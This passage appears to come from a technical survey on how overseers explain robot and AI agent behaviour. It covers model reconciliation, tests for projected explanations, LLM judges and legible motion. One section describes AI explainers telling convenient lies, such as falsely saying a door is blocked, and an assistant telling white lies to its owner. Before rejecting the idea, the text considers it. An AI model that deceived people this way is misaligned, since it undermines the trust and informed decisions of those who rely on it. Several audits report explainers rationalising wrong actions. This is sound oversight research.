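In this notation, π_R is what the robot will do, and π_H(R) is what the person expects it to do. The other two terms are what the person will do and what the robot expects the person to do, and d measures how far each expectation is from the actual behavior. Moorman and colleagues planned to test the method on people hosting a dinner party with a robot, and to count the facts each side still had wrong or was missing. They have published the proposal but no results.

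The stopping rule measures agreement, and two parties can agree on a mistake. If the host and the robot both believe that a vegetarian guest eats meat, they will predict each other perfectly and serve the guest a steak. The planned tests wouldn't reveal this problem, because neither side starts with a false belief.

An overseer faces a further difficulty because the agent takes no part in its conversation with the listener. Suppose a listener insists that the Fetch has no need to tuck its arm in an empty hall, and the overseer revises its model of the robot to match. The two now agree, but the robot still tucks its arm. An overseer should therefore handle corrections about the world differently from corrections about the agent. If the listener reports a crate in the corridor, the overseer can tell the robot, but it should check with the robot any claim about how the robot decides.

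### Conversation compared with templates

A conversation lets listeners choose what to hear about. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, by Guilhem Fouilhé and colleagues, tests whether this helps, using the family task with the 224 clashes. Each activity was worth points, and 131 participants had 15 minutes to find the most valuable set that fitted into the day. All of them could ask why an activity didn't fit or what they would have to give up to include it. In one group, 65 people picked questions from a fixed list and got a templated reply listing every relevant clash. The other 66 could type their own questions or click on suggested ones, and a language model (GPT-4.1 mini) selected and summarised the answers. In both groups, a planning algorithm found the clashes.

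People who talked to the language model scored an average of 20.8 points out of 27, and those who used templates scored 20.5, a difference that was not significant. But the language-model group rated the explanations significantly more helpful. They also asked half as many questions (11.4 against 22.8), though one typed question could set off several queries to the planning algorithm.

Within the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but the template group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that people who engage with the conversation benefit more from it. Alternatively, keener participants may have both asked more questions and tried harder. Few people wanted a long discussion, and half of the conversations ended after one question and one answer. The researchers had added suggested questions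 because people in a pilot study struggled to think of their own, and participants took about 60% of their questions from these suggestions.

The researchers reviewed 100 randomly chosen questions and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly, but they didn't measure whether its summaries of the answers were correct. For anyone building an explainer, that is the main gap in their checks. A parent who hears about two clashes out of twelve has to trust that the language model picked the two that matter and described them accurately, and higher ratings don't show that it did. People may fail to notice invented details, as Zhang and colleagues found with their search-and-rescue agents.

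### When a false explanation is shorter

If an explainer is no longer limited to telling the listener what is in the agent's model, it can choose from many false explanations as well as all the true ones. The shortest available explanation will therefore either get shorter or stay the same length.

*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) describes a rescuer who takes a winding route through a building after an earthquake. A teammate with the old floor plan asks why. Rubble blocks the direct route in several places, and the rescuer would have to list every pile, because if only one were mentioned, the teammate would still see a shorter way round it. Alternatively, the rescuer could explain the whole route by falsely saying that a certain door is blocked.

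A planning program could find such lies with the same search that finds true explanations. Sreedharan and colleagues note that the program would have to search far more possibilities, so a lie may take longer to compute even though it takes less time to say. They suggest that a language model could help make invented facts believable.

The case for allowing this is that time and attention can be scarce. A teammate who is directing a rescue may not be able to take in an explanation that covers five piles of rubble, and the short lie leads them to accept a route that is in fact the best. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare this to medicine, where doctors have long withheld bad news or prescribed placebos for the patient's good. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) describes a hypothetical personal assistant that tells its owner white lies to get them to eat healthily.

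Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people what they thought of the lie about the door. Some imagined telling it to a human teammate, some imagined telling it to a robot, and some judged a robot that told it to a human. Opinions were divided but leaned towards approval, and about 60% approved of lying to a robot. When the researchers added that the teammate would probably find out, the approval disappeared, except among those whose teammate was a robot.

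This is weak evidence that people would accept lies from machines. Participants were told that the lie would work, and none had to imagine being the person deceived. Their approval depended on the lie going undetected, which suggests that many of them expected the teammate to object.

The objections are strong. A patient can't consent to treatment that the doctor has misdescribed, and Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite a case in which a court found against a surgeon who hadn't mentioned a 1–2% risk of paralysis. The harm from lies also accumulates, because placebos stop working once patients know that doctors prescribe them. Medicine at least aims to end the patient's dependence on the doctor, while people's dealings with machines generally have no such end point. Sreedharan and colleagues add that the machine may be wrong, perhaps because of a faulty sensor, and that people may forgive an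 honest mistake more readily than a lie that turned out badly.

The listener will also go on using the false belief. The teammate who thinks the door is blocked won't take a victim out through it, even if it is the nearest exit. The lie looks like an easy solution only if these later effects are ignored. An overseer's listeners use its explanations to predict and repair an agent, so this seems reason enough to rule out such lies.

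### Omission, simplification and falsehood

A ban on false statements still allows brief explanations. In the same survey, Chakraborti and Kambhampati offered another short explanation, that the left and right parts of the building don't connect in the upper half of the map. This is true, although the rescuer hadn't thought about the route in those terms. Only 15% of the people with a human teammate objected to it, and more than half approved.

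To tell acceptable shortcuts from false ones, a builder can imagine later giving the listener the agent's full model and ask what would happen to each statement in the explanation.

| Statement about the Fetch | Once the listener has the full model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Moving requires a tucked arm | It stands, and the listener adds the facts about the torso | Omission |
| The robot has to fold itself up before it drives | It stands, and the listener learns what "fold up" involves | Simplification |
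| The robot tucks its arm to avoid dropping the block | The listener has to take it back | Falsehood |

The statement about the two halves of the building passes this check, since a list of all the rubble would only confirm it.

A true explanation can still be dangerous if it leaves something out, as when an operator hears about the lowered torso but not the tucked arm. The builder should therefore also ask whether an omitted fact would change what the listener is about to do. The overseer can leave out the arm requirement for a visitor watching the robot, but must tell an operator who is about to take the controls.

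Both questions require the agent's full model, which an outside overseer doesn't have. Sreedharan and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the speaker knows it to be false. An overseer that sincerely but wrongly says the agent tucked its arm to avoid dropping the block therefore isn't lying, but it still misleads the operator. The overseer can instead report what it has observed, such as "In all 12 deliveries so far, it tucked its arm before driving." That statement is short, and if the record is accurate, the listener will never have to revise it.

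## Testing whose model an explanation reflects

Since nobody can spot a projected explanation just by reading it, a builder has to change something that the explanation ought to depend on and see whether the explanation changes with it. A reasonable procedure has four steps:

1. Withhold the evidence about the agent and ask for an explanation anyway.
2. Hide the task's identity, so that the overseer can't rely on what it has read about the task.
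3. Swap the agent for one that does the same task differently.
4. Ask for predictions of what the agent will do, and score them in situations where the overseer itself would do something else.

### Withholding the evidence

For this test, the builder removes the recordings, trial results and any other evidence about the agent from the prompt, and leaves the rest unchanged. If the overseer gives much the same explanation as before, the evidence contributed little to it.

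Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, ran this test on a language model that explains refusals. Requests, such as a family's application for public housing, are decided by fixed rules, and the model tells applicants why they were refused. An explanation counts as useful if some change to the facts it cites would get the request approved. With the rules in its prompt, Gemma 4 31B gave useful explanations for 97% of refusals. Without them, the rate was 58% overall, and for public housing it fell from 100% to 15%. The explanations therefore depended on the rules, but someone who saw only the 58% figure might have assumed that the model had been given them.

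An explainer can sometimes score just as well without access to the model it explains. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) tested explainers on classifiers that predict diabetes, credit risk and reoffending. A second language model read each explanation and predicted which way the classifier's output would move after an edit to the input, so guessing would score about 0.5. An explainer with no access to the classifier scored 0.74, while four that could query it scored between 0.65 and 0.71. General knowledge was enough because the classifiers relied on familiar associations, such as the link between high blood glucose and diabetes. On classifiers like these, an explainer could always attribute its own assumptions to the classifier and still get a good score.

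Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control on tools that read a model's activations in *Would This Change Your Answer?* They found that the tools didn't help an AI agent predict the results of experiments any better than the transcript alone did.

A person or model that already understands the task can make good predictions even from a useless explanation, so a test also needs to control for what the reader already knows. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* has an observer predict a model's answer to a slightly altered question, once with the model's explanation of its original answer and once without. It credits the explanation only with the improvement between the two.

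An unchanged explanation doesn't prove that the overseer is projecting, because the agent may work the way the overseer expected. An overseer that has never seen the Pong agent will explain its play as following the ball, which is correct for some Pong agents. The builder needs the later steps to tell these cases apart.

### Hiding the task

An overseer that recognises a well-known game has probably been trained on a lot of text about how players fail at it. In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how much this matters. They collected 91 failures by trained agents: 47 in Frozen Lake, where the agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole, and 44 in Lunar Lander, where it has to land a spacecraft without tipping over. GPT-5, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 explained each failure from the agent's last two positions and last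 move in Frozen Lake, or from the last 50 steps of the flight in Lunar Lander.

The models then explained the Lunar Lander failures again from a prompt that disguised the game by leaving out its name and listing the eight numbers that describe the lander in reverse order. GPT-5 scored every explanation on six qualities, including correctness, which it judged by comparing the explanation with one that a person had written.

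Under the disguise, explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct, and DeepSeek-R1's became more correct. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues think GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 had been drawing on their memory of the game, while DeepSeek-R1 worked more directly from the recorded flight. The judge also found GPT-5's and Llama 3.2's explanations more concise and more helpful under the disguise, even though they were less correct.

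The differences were modest, and Suntharamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that their disguise may not have hidden much. They describe only the two changes, and one of the game's actions is called "fire main engine". A model that still saw that name could easily have guessed the rest. A simple check is to ask the overseer what task it thinks it is seeing. If it answers "Lunar Lander", the disguise has failed and the scores mean very little.

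A fall in correctness is also ambiguous, because the game's name gives a model useful information, such as how the engines and gravity work. Removing it could make explanations worse even if the model had never projected anything. An explanation that describes a typical Lunar Lander crash but contradicts the recorded flight would be a clearer sign of projection.

The questions were about crashes, not directly about the agents' reasons. An overseer can correctly say that the lander came down at too steep an angle without knowing why the agent fired its engine. So a high score would show that the overseer can diagnose a crash, which is only part of explaining an agent.

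GPT-5 was also the judge, so it scored its own explanations alongside those of the other models. Language models may favour their own output, so GPT-5's narrow lead over DeepSeek-R1 is weak evidence that its explanations were better. The fall in its own correctness is harder to dismiss, since the same judge scored both versions. One of the researchers read all the explanations and found the scores mostly reliable, but this was a single person's check. All three models are also more than a year old, and current ones may behave differently.

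*Generation, Not Selection* (2026) tested a much stronger disguise on another problem. In the test, a language model read a log of permitted and refused requests for access to a system and proposed the rules behind them. It recovered all the rules when the log used real names, but only a third when the researchers replaced every name and value with codes such as "A1" and "v001". The requests and the prompt were otherwise the same. This was one run on one dataset. Feedback about mistakes raised recovery by 0.111 with the codes, compared with 0.333 with real names.

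An overseer that depends this heavily on names will have trouble with an agent whose symbols have unusual meanings. The codes are only for the test. The listener will need ordinary words, so the builder can keep a list for translating the codes back.

### Changing the agent

If two agents do the same task for different reasons, their explanations should differ. This is why the gap between Zhang and colleagues' rescuing and exploring agents was informative.

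Kim and colleagues built a larger test of this kind in the survival game Crafter. They trained three agents with different rewards: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one avoids attacking monsters. Two agents can take the same action in the same situation for different reasons, so an explanation that would suit any sensible player isn't good enough. The test has 41 questions, such as why the agent makes a pickaxe when it could make a sword.

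To score an explanation, a language model reads it and writes five predictions. Each prediction consists of a change to the game's state and the action that the explanation implies the agent will then take. The researchers make each change, run the agent and check whether it takes the predicted action.

| Explainer | Predictions that came true | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
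| Tools, but no checking | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Tools, then a second look at its own draft | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Tools, then trials of the draft's claims on the agent | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The last two columns are ratings by a language model, and they are nearly the same for every explainer. Someone relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the explainer whose predictions came true about three times as often as those of the explainer with no tools. Giving the explainer tools hardly helped, and neither did asking it to reconsider its draft. Its predictions improved substantially only when it split the draft into separate claims and tested the doubtful ones by running the agent in altered situations. This took about two and a half times as much text processing as using the tools without checking.

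Most builders don't have three trained agents to compare, but they can often make a second one by altering the first. Kim and colleagues did this with the classifiers for diabetes, credit and reoffending by removing each one's most important input (blood glucose, for diabetes) and retraining it. The explainer with no access to the classifiers kept assuming that the usual inputs mattered, and its score fell from 0.74 to 0.60 in the paper's tables, or to 0.68 in its text. The explainer that tested its claims scored 0.70 before and 0.71 after. These results are only suggestive, because retraining also changes other things about a classifier and the drop came mainly from the reoffending classifier.

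For the Fetch, somebody could copy the planning file, remove the rule that the arm must be tucked, and add a penalty for driving with the arm out. An overseer that has only records of ordinary deliveries should then say that it can't tell which of the two robots it is watching.

### Where the overseer and the agent disagree

Kim and colleagues point out a weakness in their scoring. The tests for each explanation come from the explanation itself, so one that makes a few obvious claims may get easier tests than a more ambitious one. They suggest adding a fixed set of situations that doesn't depend on the explanation. The most useful situations to include are those in which the overseer would act differently from the agent.

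In a constructed example, an agent has two possible actions, and the builder picks 100 states. In a separate conversation, with no information about the agent, the overseer chooses the action it would take in each state. Its choice matches the agent's in 90 states and differs in 10. Three explainers then predict what the agent will do.

| Explainer | Right in the 90 shared states | Right in the 10 disputed states | Overall |
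|---|---|---|---|
| Projects its own choice every time | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| Has learned something about the agent | 80 | 8 | 88% |
| Always predicts the opposite of its own choice | 0 | 10 | 10% |

The explainer that only projects gets 90% overall and 0% in the disputed states. It also beats the one that has learned something about the agent, so a builder who compared only the overall scores would choose the wrong explainer. In general,

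overall accuracy = q × (accuracy in shared states) + (1 − q) × (accuracy in disputed states)

where q is the fraction of states in which the overseer would act as the agent does. The better the agent is at its task, and the better the overseer understands that task, the closer q gets to 1 and the less the disputed states count. A stronger overseer can therefore get a higher overall score while knowing no more about the agent.

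The third row is included because a builder might use only disputed states. An overseer that detected this could answer correctly every time by reversing its own choice. The builder should mix disputed and undisputed states, leave them unlabelled, and report a separate score for each kind.

Ten disputed states are too few to measure accuracy precisely. Eight right out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy from about 49% to 94%. At the same rate of disagreement, the builder would have to go through about 1,000 states to find 100 disputed ones, which is easy in a simulator but slow with a robot arm.

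Some agents, such as the Pong agent that follows its opponent's paddle, rarely disagree with the overseer in ordinary conditions. The builder then has to create disagreement, for example by freezing the opponent.

An overseer can predict an agent's behavior correctly and still give the wrong reason for it, as GPT-4 sometimes did with the fixed-route agents. Testing predictions in more varied states makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

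### Exact answers about the task

All these tests need a source of right answers, which software testers call an oracle (no relation to the activation oracles that read a model's internals). Running the agent provides one for questions about what it does. Gross and Spieker use a model checker, a program that works through every state a system can reach and computes exact probabilities. Theirs is called Storm, and for each state s it computes

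- V(s), the highest probability of reaching the goal from s under any policy
- Q(s, a), the same probability if the agent takes action a first and then acts as well as possible
- D(s), the lowest probability of ending up somewhere unsafe

The language model gets a written description of the task and answers questions that these numbers settle.

| Subject of the question | Example | How the checker settles it |
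|---|---|---|
| One state | How likely is success from here? | V(s) |
| One state | Does every successful run pass through here? | It turns the state into a trap and sees whether the goal is still within reach |
| The actions in a state | Which is best, which is worst, and how do they rank? | It sorts them by Q(s, a) |
| Several states | Is success impossible from any of these? | It looks for a state with V(s) = 0 |
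| Two states | Which is safer? | It compares D(s) |

The test covers seven small tasks, including a slippery grid, two classic puzzles, a stock market and a dam. For each type of question, it favours the states that should be hardest. For instance, the question about the best action is harder when only one of four actions is best than when three are tied for best.

On the hard questions, Qwen3.5, a model that reasons step by step, passed 85%, Gemma 4 31B passed 70%, and random guessing passed 51%. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, did worse than guessing, at 43%. On randomly chosen states, it scored 55% and guessing scored 54%.

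Qwen3.5 scored 99% on the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river and 98% on the one about measuring water with jugs, but only 59% on job scheduling, where guessing scored 53%. It may have memorized the puzzles, which appear in many books and websites. They are also simpler than the scheduling task, where jobs take a random amount of time. Renaming the wolf, goat and cabbage would be a quick way to test how much memory contributed.

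All these questions concern the best possible behaviour, so passing them is necessary but not sufficient for explaining a particular agent. Take an agent that always picks the second-best action in a three-step task. At each step, the best action succeeds with probability 0.9 and the second-best with probability 0.8, and any failure ends the attempt. An overseer that understands the task perfectly will name the best action at every step and give the highest possible chance of success as 0.9³, or about 73%. The model checker will mark these answers correct. But if the overseer assumes that the agent also picks the best action, it will predict the agent's next action wrongly at every step and overestimate the agent's chance of success, which is 0.8³, or about 51%.

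The checker can also answer questions about the agent. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, so the task becomes a Markov chain, in which each state leads to the next with known probabilities. Gross and Spieker note that questions about a particular policy would fit the same scheme, although they tested only questions about optimal behaviour. In the example, the checker would return 51%, and the overseer that answered 73% would fail.

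That would be a better test, but it would still miss some wrong reasons. Two agents that choose the same action in every reachable state produce the same Markov chain, even if they respond to different things. The method also needs a complete formal model of a fairly small task. Gross and Spieker hope that results on such tasks indicate how far to trust the same language models elsewhere. This is reasonable when a model fails on a four-by-four grid, but passing there is little evidence of how it would explain a warehouse robot.

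### Explanations of wrong readings and wrong actions

Most tests use agents that are working properly, but an overseer matters most when something has gone wrong. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) audited GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini as explainers of an agent for an electricity grid. The agent estimates demand from German data and raises or lowers generation. At each hourly step, the explainer receives the agent's previous estimate, the new reading, the updated estimate, the forecast and the action, and writes a sentence explaining the action.

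For ten steps, the agent's demand readings were wrong. The three models wrote 30 explanations during that time, and none of them pointed out a mismatch, questioned the reading or recommended a check. Zero out of 30 doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If an explainer flags the problem with probability p each time, the chance of 30 misses in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p:

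p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The result rules out a rate above about 10%, with 95% confidence. This assumes the 30 explanations are independent, which they probably aren't, because they cover the same ten consecutive hours. With only ten independent cases, the limit would be about 26%.

Raval and colleagues are cautious about what their results show. They tested only one size of error, which shifted the agent's estimate by at most 0.9% of the grid's capacity, little more than the estimate's usual error. They didn't compare the language models with a simple statistical alarm, which might have missed the problem too. They also prompted the explainers to focus on practical implications and avoid the maths.

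These explanations weren't projections either, because they accurately described the agent's false belief. An overseer can pass every test for projection and still repeat the agent's mistakes. To catch them, it needs its own source of information about the world.

The second part of the audit is closer to projection. Raval and colleagues picked steps where the agent changed generation in the opposite direction to the next change in demand, even though its own planner rated an action in the other direction as better. Each model explained 20 of these wrong actions. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16, and Gemini justified 19. With so few cases, the difference between the models could easily be due to chance. The figures in the explanations were correct, but the reasons were sensible aims for grid controllers in general, such as keeping costs down or smoothing out demand.

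The prompt asked why the agent chose the action and presented the action as deliberate, so a model that supplied a reason was following instructions. Raval and colleagues didn't try a neutral question, such as whether the action fitted the situation. Still, many operators would word the question as the prompt did. The researchers also didn't record how they picked the 20 cases from about eight days of data, so the rates may not hold more widely.

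An operator learns little from a justification under such a prompt. The models justified 51 of 60 wrong actions, or 85%. If they also justified every right action, and one action in five were wrong, then out of 100 actions they would justify all 80 right ones and 17 of the 20 wrong ones. An operator who read a justification should then lower the estimated chance of a wrong action only from 20% to about 18% (17 in 97).

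Raval and colleagues didn't measure how often the models justify right actions, so the true figure could be a little different. Any test of an explainer should include both right and wrong actions and compare how often the explainer defends each. If the rates are similar, even a well-written defence doesn't help a reader tell whether an action was wrong.

### Language models as judges

Running the agent to check every claim takes effort, so many researchers ask a language model to grade the explanations. How well this works depends heavily on the question. In one of Arunkumar V's cases, a family is refused public housing because it has too much money and already owns a suitable home, though either reason would be enough. The explanation truthfully mentions the money but leaves out the home, so a family that spends the money and applies again will be refused again because it still owns the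 home.

Arunkumar V computed exactly which explanations would help and compared this with ratings by three language models. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the models gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely distinguished explanations that would help from those that wouldn't. A model's chance of rating a randomly chosen useful explanation above a useless one was 0.56 to 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5. The ratings also didn't reliably pick out explanations that named a real cause of the refusal (0.54 to 0.56).

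The researcher also asked the judges whether the request would succeed if the applicant changed exactly what the explanation mentioned. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. Asking a judge about a consequence is clearly better than asking about correctness in general. But here the consequence follows from written rules. Nobody has the rules for a learned policy, and a judge that predicts what the agent would do may rely on the same expectations as the overseer. The researcher also needed the exact answers to show that two of the judges were good and the third wasn't.

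Judges are also more likely to accept a wrong answer when it comes with a plausible explanation. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 14 models marked answers to questions about images. They rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average when no explanation was given, but only 29.7% when each answer came with an ordinary justification. Deliberately persuasive arguments had no more effect than plain ones. Generic filler that didn't specifically support the answer didn't have this effect, so the judges were responding to the content of the explanations, not just their presence.

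The same justifications also made the judges reject fewer right answers. This offset most of the accuracy lost by accepting more wrong ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they had explanations. Because judges differ, a builder should test the one they plan to use on explanations known to be wrong, and look at those results separately.

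Difficult situations also make judging harder. In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models audit the explanations that poker-playing language models gave for their own moves. The auditors' scores correlated at only 0.29 to 0.39 with fixed checks based on the odds and the rules. Perfect agreement was unlikely because the fixed checks looked only at the moves, while the auditors also read the players' reasoning. But agreement was even weaker later in a hand, when there was more to take into account.

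The auditors did much better with simpler judgments. The players also kept running estimates of their opponents' styles, and the auditors judged whether an estimate was too high or too low with 95% to nearly 100% accuracy. Their finer scores had correlations with the opponents' real behaviour ranging from 0.12 to 0.72. Wang and colleagues recommend relying on categories and rankings more than on absolute scores. If a judge is assessing an explanation of a Pong agent, it is better to ask "Does this explanation predict that the paddle will stop?" than "How faithful is this explanation from 1 to 10?", and somebody can check the answer by running the agent.

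People's ratings have a similar weakness, since participants in Zhang and colleagues' study didn't reliably prefer the explanations that helped them predict the agent. Ratings are still worth collecting to find out whether listeners can understand an explanation and want to use it.

### Choosing among the tests

| Test | What a good result rules out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the evidence | The overseer would have given the same explanation without seeing the agent | The overseer uses the evidence but misreads it |
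| Hide the task's identity | The explanation depends on remembering a famous task | The overseer sees through the disguise, or brings in general expectations that need no name |
| Change the agent, keep the task | One stock explanation serves for every agent | Differences between agents that nobody thought to build |
| Score predictions in disputed states | The overseer just predicts what it would do itself | Right predictions for wrong reasons, and states outside the sample |
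| Exact questions about the task | The overseer doesn't understand which actions are good or safe | Everything particular to this agent, such as a habit of taking the second-best action |
| Exact questions about the agent's policy | The overseer is wrong about what this agent will do or how often it succeeds | Different reasons that lead to the same actions |
| Include wrong actions and wrong readings | The overseer defends whatever the agent does | Kinds of fault that the test doesn't include |
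| Ratings by people | Listeners find the explanation confusing or unhelpful | Convincing explanations that are false of the agent |
| Ratings by language models | Poor writing and irrelevant answers | Projections that the judge shares, and wrong claims with plausible support |

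## Making the agent's behaviour easier to interpret

If an overseer keeps failing these tests, the builder can change the agent instead of the explanations. People have less reason to ask about an agent that does what they expect, and they don't have to ask where it is going if its first few moves make that obvious.

Researchers use three terms for behaviour that is easy to interpret. Behaviour is explicable if it is close to what an observer expects from an agent with a known goal. It is legible if the observer can tell from the first part of it which goal the agent is pursuing, and predictable if an observer who knows the goal can tell what the remaining steps will be. For example, if a delivery robot only ever goes to two places, its behaviour is legible when it turns towards one of them, the loading bay, and away from the other. If two corridors lead to the bay and the robot could still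 take either, its behaviour isn't yet predictable. If it then takes the corridor that looks longer, its behaviour isn't explicable either.

The terms vary between fields. Roboticists often call motion "predictable" when it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. Planning researchers call nearly the same property "explicable".

### Conforming or explaining

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, set two conditions for an explicable plan. It has to reach the goal in the agent's model, and its cost in the listener's model has to be close to the lowest possible:

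C(π, M_A) < ∞ and C(π, M_L) ≈ C_min(M_L)

The plan may cost the agent more than necessary. Model reconciliation does the opposite, keeping the agent's best plan and changing the listener's model.

The first condition rules out some expected plans, such as driving the Fetch robot with its arm out. The robot then has to do something unexpected, which someone still has to explain.

When both options are open, a planner can weigh one against the other. Chakraborti and colleagues' planner looks for the plan π and explanation E that minimise

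|E| + α × (C(π, M_A) − C_min(M_A))

where |E| is the number of statements in the explanation, and the plan has to be optimal in the listener's model once the listener has heard them. The number α sets how many statements it is worth making to save the agent one unit of cost. If α is high, the agent acts efficiently and explains more. If α is zero, it chooses whatever plan needs the least explanation, however expensive.

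In a test of this approach, a robot has to photograph part of a damaged building for a commander with an old map. The route the commander expects is blocked. The robot's best route goes through a gap where a wall has collapsed, but justifying it requires three corrections to the map. The robot can instead clear some rubble and take a more familiar route, which requires only one correction.

On average, the robot's lowest-cost plans in the study with people had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 statements. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one statement, and plans that fully matched the commander's expectations had a cost of 16 and needed none. These averages come from different sets of maps, but treating them as three options for one job shows how the planner's choice depends on α. The planner picks the option with the lowest score in each column.

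| Plan | Statements | Cost | Score, α = 1 | Score, α = 0.2 | Score, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| What the commander expects | 0 | 16 | 10.5 | 2.1 | 1.05 |

The compromise wins whenever α is between about 0.13 and 0.5.

The compromise may be less useful than its score suggests. It shortened the explanation, but the 27 people in the study asked for one about as often when they saw a compromise plan as when they saw the robot's optimal plan, since both looked wasteful on their maps. A builder who mainly wants to avoid interruptions could add a fixed penalty for giving any explanation. With a penalty of 1 and α at 0.2, the scores become 3.5, 2.6 and 2.1, and the robot does what the commander expects.

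People also differed in how often they asked. They seemed to fall into two groups, one much more cautious than the other, so Chakraborti and colleagues suggest learning a separate α for each person.

Like the search for explanations alone, this search is slow and requires knowing the listener's model. One problem about a robot bartender, with ten differences between the two models, took 93 minutes. The formula also leaves out the effort of following an explanation or checking a complicated plan.

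Even so, conforming is sometimes clearly the better choice. A robot in a collapsed building or on Mars may have very little bandwidth for explanations. A household robot that has just received a software update could keep to its old habits for most tasks and introduce new abilities a few at a time, to avoid alarming its owner. But conforming is a bad choice when the expected plan looks efficient only because the listener doesn't know about a safety rule.

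### Revealing the goal early

An explicable plan assumes that the observer already knows the goal. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, considered an observer who has to work out the goal by watching. Their observer expects the robot to be efficient, so a goal seems less likely if the robot's movements so far would be a detour on the way to it. For each possible goal G, the probability is

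P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−[cost so far + cheapest cost from here to G − cheapest cost from the start to G]) × P(G)

The bracket is the length of the detour, and P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand.

Suppose a warehouse robot moves along a square grid of aisles. The packing table is two aisles to the right and three forward, and the loading bay is two to the left and three forward. Both are 5 moves away, and both seem equally likely. The robot is going to the packing table, and its first move is to the right. That costs 1 and leaves the table 4 away and the bay 6 away. The detour is 1 + 4 − 5 = 0 for the table and 1 + 6 − 5 = 2 for the bay, so the probability of the table is

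1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

Now suppose an overseer is watching, and its map shows a doorway off the first aisle on the right that leads to the loading bay in 4 moves, although the doorway was bricked up last year. In the overseer's model, the bay is still 5 moves from the start, but after the robot's first move it is only 4 away, the same as the table. Neither goal involves a detour, and the overseer gives each a probability of 0.50. The same move is legible to an observer with the right map but ambiguous to the overseer.

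The measure scores a whole path by averaging the probability of the true goal over time, with more weight on early moments. The weight is often the time remaining. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) still uses this version, with path length as the cost. The table applies the measure to two routes to the packing table, using whole moves. The last column is for an observer who believes the doorway exists.

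| Moves made | Right first | Forward first | Right first, doorway on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Legibility score | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Both routes take five moves, so this robot can become much more legible at no cost, just by turning first.

Behaviour that is easier to interpret is often less efficient. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) describe a robot hand that reaches for one of two objects standing close together. People who know the target expect the hand to take the direct path, but that path passes near both objects for much of the way. A path that bends away from the wrong object is longer but lets observers identify the target sooner. They compare the two paths to handwriting.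 People expect a diary to be in its owner's everyday scrawl, while a note to somebody else takes more effort and is easier to read.

A robot can also exaggerate its motion too much. In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), moderate exaggeration made motion significantly more legible to novices, but too much confused them and made them less confident about what the robot intended. The formula doesn't predict this because it considers only the listed goals, while a person who sees an arm swing far out to one side may wonder whether it is broken. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far the motion can stray from what people expect.

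The formula is also sensitive to the units of cost. If the warehouse robot's costs were in half-moves, the detour to the bay would be 4 instead of 2, and the probability after one move would be 0.98. Someone has to choose a scale that matches how quickly people make up their minds. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) instead uses a ratio, dividing the cost of the best plan for a goal by the cost of the best plan that includes the observed moves. For the first move to the right, the ratio is 5/5 for the table and 5/7 for the bay in any units, but the method still has a setting for how strongly the ratio affects the observer's beliefs.

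Persiani and Hellström also address the problem of the bricked-up doorway. To judge its legibility, a robot needs an estimate of the observer's model of the robot, because the observer uses that model to interpret its moves. The robot's own map and the observer's general beliefs about the world aren't enough. If the observer's model of the robot differs too much from the robot's own model, the robot may need to explain itself before its movements can be legible. Persiani and Hellström exclude such cases by assuming that every planning problem the robot faces has exactly one valid counterpart in the observer's model. In their tests on standard planning problems, making behaviour more legible generally made it less efficient, and some domains left much less room for legibility than others.

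These methods plan each movement, so they don't directly apply to a policy that has already learned what to do. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes newer work that rewards a policy during training for scoring well on legibility, or trains a separate model to predict which goal people will infer. Either approach can make a learned agent more legible, but requires retraining it.

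### The benefits for people

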